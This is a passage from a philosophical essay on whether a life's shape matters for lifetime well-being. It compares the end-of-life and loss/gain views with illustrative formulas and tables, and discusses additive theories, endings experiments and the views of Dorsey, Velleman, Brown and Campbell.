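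The extra weight depends on how well off the person is at the end, not on how that compares with the beginning, so making a childhood worse achieves nothing. Fletcher compares this to an argument in the debate about equality. Someone who values equality for its own sake must see something good in making the better-off worse off, even if nobody gains. Giving extra weight to helping the badly off avoids this implication, because the weight depends on how badly off they are, not on how they compare with others.

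Several of Fletcher's cases concern pain. He thinks that if people had to choose when they or someone they love would suffer an episode of excruciating pain, they would avoid the last moments of life, even though pain then can have no after-effects. Learning that a loved one died in pain is worse than learning that they suffered equal pain in the middle of their life. And if two strangers are in equal agony and one of them is dying, someone with a single dose of painkiller has at least a tie-breaking reason to give it to the dying one.

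Fletcher also compares two vets, each of whom vaccinates dogs in mid-life and puts them down at the end. One gives a painful vaccination, which the dog immediately forgets, and a painless death. The other gives a painless vaccination and a painful death. Fletcher thinks an owner should prefer the first vet for the dog's sake. The example is useful because a dog has no life story to spoil. But an owner may dread watching a painful death, and it's hard to set that dread aside when judging what is good for the dog.

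The example of the vets doesn't help to decide between Fletcher and Glasgow, because Glasgow can prefer the same vet. On the loss/gain account, the painful vaccination is a fall followed by an equal rise, whereas the painful death is a fall with no recovery. The two views differ about pain at the beginning of life. A newborn's pain makes the rest of the life more of an improvement, so the loss/gain account implies that this pain is slightly less bad for the life as a whole than equal pain at forty. The End of Life view treats the two pains as equally bad, which seems more plausible.

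Fletcher adds an analogy with art. A bad ending can ruin a novel in a way that a weak middle chapter rarely does, and he thinks this makes it more likely that endings have special weight in lives too. He denies confusing a good life with a good story. But a novel's ending often matters because it resolves or undermines what came before. If that is why endings matter in art, the analogy supports a narrative view at least as well as his own.

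### The two views in numbers

Neither Glasgow nor Fletcher proposes a formula. Two simple ones, invented here for illustration, make the difference between their views easier to see:

*loss/gain value = sum of the periods + k × (last period − first period)*

*End of Life value = sum of the periods + m × last period*

The first formula uses only the welfare levels at the start and end of the life because the steps between them add up to the overall change. In the uphill life, for example, four gains of 20 add up to 80. The table uses Temkin's figures, with k and m both set at 0.1.

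| Life | Periods | Sum | Loss/gain | End of Life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uphill | 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 | 250 | 258 | 259 |
| Downhill | 90, 70, 50, 30, 10 | 250 | 242 | 251 |
| Downhill with a slightly better end | 90, 70, 50, 30, 12 | 252 | 244.2 | 253.2 |
| Uphill with a worse start | 0, 30, 50, 70, 90 | 240 | 249 | 249 |

The uphill life scores highest under both formulas, even when the downhill life has two extra points. Taking 10 points from the uphill life's childhood lowers its total to 249 under both. The total falls by the full 10 points under the End of Life formula but by 9 under the loss/gain formula, because the steeper rise adds one point.

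Fletcher denies that this one point gives even an outweighed reason for a worse start. In general, lowering welfare in the first period by some amount loses that amount and adds k times as much through the steeper slope, so a worse start never makes the life better overall as long as k is below 1. This matches Glasgow's limit, since the value of the slope is then always less than the difference in welfare between its ends.

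The arithmetic also weakens Fletcher's complaint that the limit is ad hoc. He thinks the limit would make even a tiny loss of well-being outweigh the whole value of an uphill shape, and he asks why the two should be so neatly ordered. But the limit applies only when someone creates a slope by lowering one of its ends, so shape can still make up for a substantial loss elsewhere. If the uphill life's third period dropped from 50 to 35, its sum would be 235, but it would still score 243 against the downhill life's 242. Fletcher's simpler objection is stronger, since a worse childhood doesn't seem to have anything in its favour.

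### When more life makes a life worse

The End of Life view has an awkward consequence of its own, which is that adding a stretch of mildly good life can make the whole life worse, because the life then ends at a lower level. Suppose the person with the uphill life lives for another twenty years at level 5. The sum rises to 255, but the bonus for the ending drops from 9 to 0.5, so the total falls from 259 to 255.5. To improve this life, the extra period's level must be above about 8 if m = 0.1, and above 45 if m = 1.

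Fletcher accepts this consequence. He could avoid it by making the extra weight so small that it only broke ties, but he thinks that would be as ad hoc as Glasgow's limit. He points out that some people would rather die before they decline, even if their remaining time would be slightly good. To him, it seems better to end life fully aware than to survive unresponsive for a few more days with only basic sensory pleasure. The example is persuasive, but the person in it loses almost everything they cared about, so it gives less support to the idea that twenty years of modest contentment could make a life worse. The loss/gain account has the same problem, since under its formula those twenty years reduce the total from 258 to 254.5.

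How serious this is depends on how long the end of a life lasts. Fletcher favours a very short period, perhaps only the last hours of conscious experience. But Velleman's downhill life goes wrong over decades, and its misery in old age would still seem to matter even if the last day were pleasant. In a life of a hundred years at a steady level, the last day would have to count as an extra 365 days to add even one per cent to the total. With a multiplier that large, one more day at a level close to zero could cancel a year's worth of well-being. A much smaller multiplier would avoid this, but then the last hours couldn't explain why the uphill life seems so much better.

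## Can lifetime well-being still be a sum of moments?

A defender of the additive view can deny that the improving life is better and explain why it seems better, or agree that it is better and argue that its moments, correctly measured, add up to more well-being.

### Denying that the uphill life is better

In *Pleasure and the Good Life* (2004), Fred Feldman defends hedonism, the theory that well-being consists in pleasure and the absence of pain, and with it the claim that lifetime well-being is a sum of moments. *It's Not the Slope that Matters* recounts his argument, which depends on whether people notice the direction their lives are taking. If they do, the person whose life is declining is unhappy about it and the person whose life is improving is pleased, so the two lives contain different amounts of pleasure. If they don't, Feldman finds it implausible that the direction affected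 how well their lives went.

Glasgow objects that this leaves out people who notice the direction, care about it, and still end up with equal totals. Suppose that regret about the decline lowers the total for Temkin's downhill life by 10 units, and that good company raises it by 10. The total is 250 again, although the person living that life knows and minds that things have got worse. A hedonist must still call the two lives equal, but that gives non-hedonists no reason to drop the preference.

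Feldman also suspects that people may be confusing the pleasure of contemplating a life with the pleasure of living it, or what makes the world better with what is good for the person. He allows that an improving life may be more worthy of pleasure than a declining one, so that pleasure taken in it counts for more, but on his view someone who takes no pleasure in the improvement still gains nothing from it.

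Donald Bruckner, in "The Shape of a Life and Desire Satisfaction" (2019), proposes that a life's shape matters only for people who want their lives to have a certain shape. This would explain why many people prefer an improving life without implying that improvement is good for everyone. A declining life could be better for someone who wanted her triumphs early. Dorsey had already argued against explaining the value of shape by desire. In his example, Nospmis, an ex-prisoner turned coach, wanted to leave prison, coach well and even redeem her mistakes, but never specifically wanted an improving life. He still thinks her turnaround adds to her well-being. However, a desire theorist can attribute that benefit to the desires she does have, especially the desire for redemption. If she hadn't cared about redemption either, it would be less obvious that the turnaround was good for her.

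### Wanting a better future

Hersch and Weltman offer a different explanation in *It's Not the Slope that Matters*. They think people are right to want the better of their possible futures, to want bad things behind them, and to want as good a life as they can get. These attitudes often favour an uphill life, but none is about the slope. For example, someone who can only stay at the same level or decline should stay level, which produces no upward slope.

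Their two Benjamin Buttons illustrate this. Backwards Button's well-being over five stages is 20, 15, 10, 5 and 2, while the Button who ages normally has the same numbers in reverse, so each life totals 52. If Backwards Button could take over the other's life after two stages, he would have 20, 15, 10, 15 and 20, a total of 80. The opposite swap would produce 2, 5, 10, 5 and 2, a total of 24. Partway through life, it makes sense to want the improving future because more well-being remains in it, even though the two complete lives have the same total.

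This explains well why a person in decline would envy a person on the rise, but it works less well for someone choosing between whole lives. At birth each Button has 52 units ahead of him and nothing behind him, so a parent with only these three concerns should be indifferent. If the parent still prefers the improving life, Hersch and Weltman have to say that the parent is imagining the child at some later age.

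Our wish to have bad things behind us gives them better support. Following the philosopher Derek Parfit, they observe that people would rather have suffered something worse yesterday than face something bad tomorrow. Someone with this preference is choosing a life with more suffering, so the preference can't be a reliable guide to which life is better as a whole. If the same attitude makes the uphill life appeal to us, that appeal is weak evidence against the additive view.

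Hersch and Weltman also challenge Glasgow's appeal to the regret that people feel about losses. Someone whose life keeps improving may feel just as much regret about missing out on a dream job. The Button who ages normally starts 18 units below the other Button and finishes 18 units above him, so he lacks as much at the beginning as the other lacks at the end. Their argument removes one reason for thinking that losses are bad in themselves, but losses could still be bad for another reason.

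Another of their cases is less effective. A genie offers to replace five past years of suffering with five happy years, and it would be strange to refuse just to keep an upward slope. But Glasgow can accept the offer, because it also increases the total. With the loss/gain formula and k = 0.1, raising the uphill life's first period from 10 to 90 adds 80 points and subtracts only 8 for the lost slope.

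Their final argument draws on stories about time travel. In Christopher Nolan's film *Tenet*, the same events begin a friendship for one man and come near its end for the other. Hersch and Weltman think both men could reasonably value those events equally, despite their different places in the two lives. Velleman could agree that the events were equally good for both men at the time and still say that they contributed differently to each life. The narrator of Ted Chiang's "Story of Your Life", who can see her future, accepts a path that ends in tragedy for the sake of the good that comes first. But that good gives her life more total welfare, so her choice doesn't show that order is irrelevant.

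### Experiments on endings

Psychologists have found that many people care about how experiences end. Ross and Simonson (1991), in *Evaluations of pairs of experiences*, ran three studies of experiences that combine a good event with a bad one. In an example Glasgow describes, people compared losing $15 and then winning $85 with the same events in reverse order. He reports that 73% expected to be happier with the sequence that ended in a gain, whether the two events left them richer or poorer overall.

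The order doesn't change the final $70, but it may change how much happiness there is. A win can wipe out the disappointment of an earlier loss, while a loss can spoil the pleasure of an earlier win. The 73% may therefore be predicting more total happiness, which is what Feldman would expect.

In *End Effects of Rated Life Quality*, Diener, Wirtz and Oishi (2001) asked people in three studies to rate whole lives. Participants rated a wonderful life that ended abruptly above one with additional, mildly pleasant years. The researchers called this the "James Dean Effect", after the film star who died at twenty-four. Participants also rated a terrible life as more desirable if it continued for some moderately bad years, which the researchers called the "Alexander Solzhenitsyn Effect", after the Russian writer who survived the Soviet labour camps.

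Both ratings conflict with addition. Adding a period at 20 to a wonderful life with two periods at 80 raises its total from 160 to 180, and adding a period at −20 to a terrible life with two periods at −80 lowers its total from −160 to −180. But Fletcher's End of Life view can accommodate both ratings. In each case the extra period changes the sum by 20 and the final level by 60 in the opposite direction, so the change in the final level outweighs the change in the sum if its multiplier, m, is greater than one third. Anyone who calls the ratings mistakes simply because they don't match the totals is assuming that the additive view is true.

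A better reason for suspicion is that the participants largely ignored how long the lives lasted. In *When More Pain is Preferred to Less* (1993), Daniel Kahneman and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged unpleasant episodes, such as exposure to loud drilling, from discomfort ratings made every five minutes. The worst rating and the final rating together accounted for 94% of the variance in the judgements, and duration explained only another 3%. Hardly anyone believes, on reflection, that the length of a painful episode matters so little. If people use a mental shortcut that leaves out duration, it could also make them exaggerate the importance of endings.

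The shortcut could still exaggerate something real, so its existence doesn't show that the preference for the uphill life is a bias. A large majority doesn't show that the preference is correct either, since most people can make the same mistake. Glasgow, citing Diener and his coauthors, notes that many people who rate the short wonderful life higher would surely choose the extra years for themselves. People may judge a life differently when they read about it than when they have to live it, and the experiments can't establish which judgement is the better guide to what is good for them.

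### Putting the story into the moments

Dorsey accepts that the uphill life can be better but denies that this refutes the additive view. He reconstructs Velleman's argument in five steps:

1. The additive view is true only if the momentary well-being in a period adds up to the person's well-being over that period.
2. Relations between events at different times, especially narrative relations, can help to determine how well a life goes.
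3. These relations cannot affect what the events contribute to momentary well-being.
4. So adding up momentary well-being does not determine how well a life goes.
5. So the additive view is false.

Dorsey replaces the third step with the claim that relations *can* affect what an event contributes to momentary well-being. He imagines someone who wanders into a theatre full of college athletes and happens to win the Heisman Trophy, the annual award for the best player in American college football. That moment would be good for him, but less good than it would be for a player who had trained for years. If so, past effort can make a present moment better, and the sum of the moments will include the value of the effort's success.

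The example is less decisive than it looks, because the two winners also differ on the night itself. The player has skill, justified pride and a likely career, while the intruder has none of these. A fairer comparison would give the intruder the same abilities and false memories of having trained. The player still seems to have an achievement that the intruder lacks, but Velleman can say that this makes the player's life better without making his evening better.

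Dorsey extends the point to later events. O. J. Simpson won the Heisman in 1968, and Dorsey thinks the win was worth less to him at the time than an identical win that led to lasting success, because it helped to frame his later downfall. Dorsey thinks the benefit can still come on the night of the award, with only its size depending on the future, so an event need not make someone better off before it happens. But the difference is small, since Simpson would still have been worse off in 1968 because of what he did decades later.

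### Velleman on the limits of a moment

Velleman rejects effects of this kind in *Well-Being and Time*. He holds that later happiness can make up for a deprived youth but can't improve it. He adds that when a man dies while still hard at work, we don't say he had been faring worse and worse towards the end because he kept acquiring ambitions he would never fulfil. Velleman's objection is that we ordinarily understand how well off someone is now as a fact about the present. He isn't objecting that the future would have to cause changes in the past, since a later event can make a past statement false without any backward causation.

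Velleman compares momentary well-being to financial well-being. Two people with the same assets, debts and attitudes to money are equally well off financially, even if one is too ill to enjoy the money. A judgement about their finances leaves out how money interacts with health, so adding a score for finances to a score for health doesn't give their overall well-being. Velleman thinks judgements about a moment similarly leave out how its goods interact with those of other moments, and that this is why well-being at each moment needn't add up to lifetime well-being. The comparison is limited because people can choose whether to look at their lives from a financial point of view, but not whether to live from one moment to the next.

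Dorsey replies that the restriction to the present is ambiguous. If it means that momentary well-being depends on the value of what happens at the time, he agrees, but adds that this value may depend on the past and future. If it means that we must ignore the past and future, it only assumes what he rejects. This is a fair reply to the comparison with finances, which illustrates Velleman's view more than it supports it. But it doesn't deal with the example of the deprived youth, where most people would refuse to revise their judgement of how the child was doing.

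In *When the Shape of a Life Matters*, Campbell (2014) suggests that "well-being" has two uses. Doctors and officials often use it for a person's present condition, which they want to track over time. Philosophers also use it for everything that is good or bad for someone at a time, which Campbell thinks can include relations to other times. He imagines a law student who endures stress and expense for a degree she will never get. He thinks it is fair to say that she is worse off now than a student whose similar efforts will succeed, because she is wasting hers. If he is right, Velleman and Dorsey are partly talking about different quantities, and only Dorsey's could add up to lifetime well-being.

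### Brown's reply

Brown argues that Dorsey's replacement premise isn't strong enough. Even if the relations between events affect the moments, they might also contribute directly to the life, as Velleman thinks. Suppose the story of a life raises the total for its moments from 250 to 270 units and adds another 10 to the life as a whole. The life is then worth 280, so the additive view is still false. Dorsey needs the stronger claim that relations contribute to well-being only through the moments. Brown grants that this would be simpler and would avoid counting the same relation twice, but he thinks it has two unacceptable results.

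One consequence is that past well-being would depend on later events. Brown imagines that the athlete who trained for the Heisman behaves so insufferably at a celebration a year later that he loses all his friends. He might then turn out to have been much worse off when he received the trophy than anyone thought. Nobody could be sure how well off they were at any time until their life was over, and perhaps not even then.

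An additive theorist could try to avoid this by assigning the whole value of a relation between events to the later one. Years of toil would make the election victory worth more, but the victory wouldn't change the value of those years. This doesn't work if Campbell's law student dies a week before her final exams, because she has no later moment whose value the wasted effort could reduce. The theorist must either lower the value of her years of study or deny that the waste made her life worse.

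Brown's other objection is that Dorsey's proposal undermines the example that made shape seem important. The two lives were meant to have equal totals, so it matters whether those totals already include the relations between events. Suppose the relations add 20 units to the uphill life and subtract 20 from the downhill life.

| What the totals of 250 include | Uphill total | Downhill total | Verdict of the additive view |
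|---|---|---|---|
| Everything except the relations | 270 after adjustment | 230 after adjustment | Uphill is better, but the full totals were never equal |
| Everything, including the relations | 250 | 250 | The lives are equally good |

If the totals leave out the relations, the uphill life contains more well-being, so there is no puzzle. If the totals include the relations, the additive view contradicts the judgement Dorsey set out to explain.

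Dorsey could answer that the example holds only the unadjusted totals equal. Brown compares this to how people who give priority to the worse off can describe two populations as having equal total welfare before applying any extra weight. He allows the redescription but says that it presupposes Dorsey's theory and so can't be used to argue for that theory. He also points out that Dorsey relies on ordinary judgements of momentary well-being that take relations into account. If people normally judge moments in that way, their reaction to the two lives is probably not based on unadjusted totals.

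The charge of presupposing the theory seems too strong. Velleman excludes relations to other times from momentary well-being, so the totals he holds equal are already unadjusted in Dorsey's sense. Dorsey can accept Velleman's example and disagree only about whether those totals measure everything good for the person at each moment. Brown's point about ordinary judgements is harder to answer because it's unclear what readers hold equal when they imagine the two lives.

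### Can something be good for a person at no time?

Campbell thinks readers usually imagine changes in happiness, achievement, knowledge and friendship, not in an all-inclusive measure of well-being. This supports using unadjusted totals. He accepts that a decline in these basic goods can itself be bad for a person, but thinks it is bad at particular times. If we knew that a happy child's life would steadily get worse, it would make sense to call her unfortunate already, although she would still be doing well overall.

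In Temkin's figures, a loss of 4 units in every period would change the downhill life to 86, 66, 46, 26 and 6, for a total of 230. A gain of 4 units in every period would raise the uphill life's total to 270. The additive view could then rank the two lives as most people do. But the child would be slightly worse off at ten because of what happens to her at seventy, which is the kind of effect Velleman and Brown find implausible.

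Campbell denies that the shape of *all-inclusive* momentary well-being could be good for anyone. Suppose that having exactly Charlie Chaplin's curve of well-being gives a person 5 units of well-being at age forty, and that Chaplin's level at that age was 50. If the 50 includes this benefit, Chaplin needed the benefit to have the curve that gave it to him. If it doesn't, his level was 55, and he didn't have that curve. The benefit therefore can't occur at any particular time, and Campbell doubts that a benefit or harm that occurs at no time makes sense.

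He imagines that you receive a note from a trusted source about a serious harm of this sort. You realise that it isn't bad for you now, never was and never will be. You might reasonably stop worrying, which is not how people ordinarily respond to serious harm. But Velleman can reply that checking each moment overlooks a person's interest in their life as a whole. A woman who learns that she will die painlessly in her sleep at thirty may find no moment at which her death will be bad for her, and still not be consoled. Campbell recognises that death raises the same puzzle, and anyone who shares his doubt must either find a time at which her death harms her or deny that it harms her.
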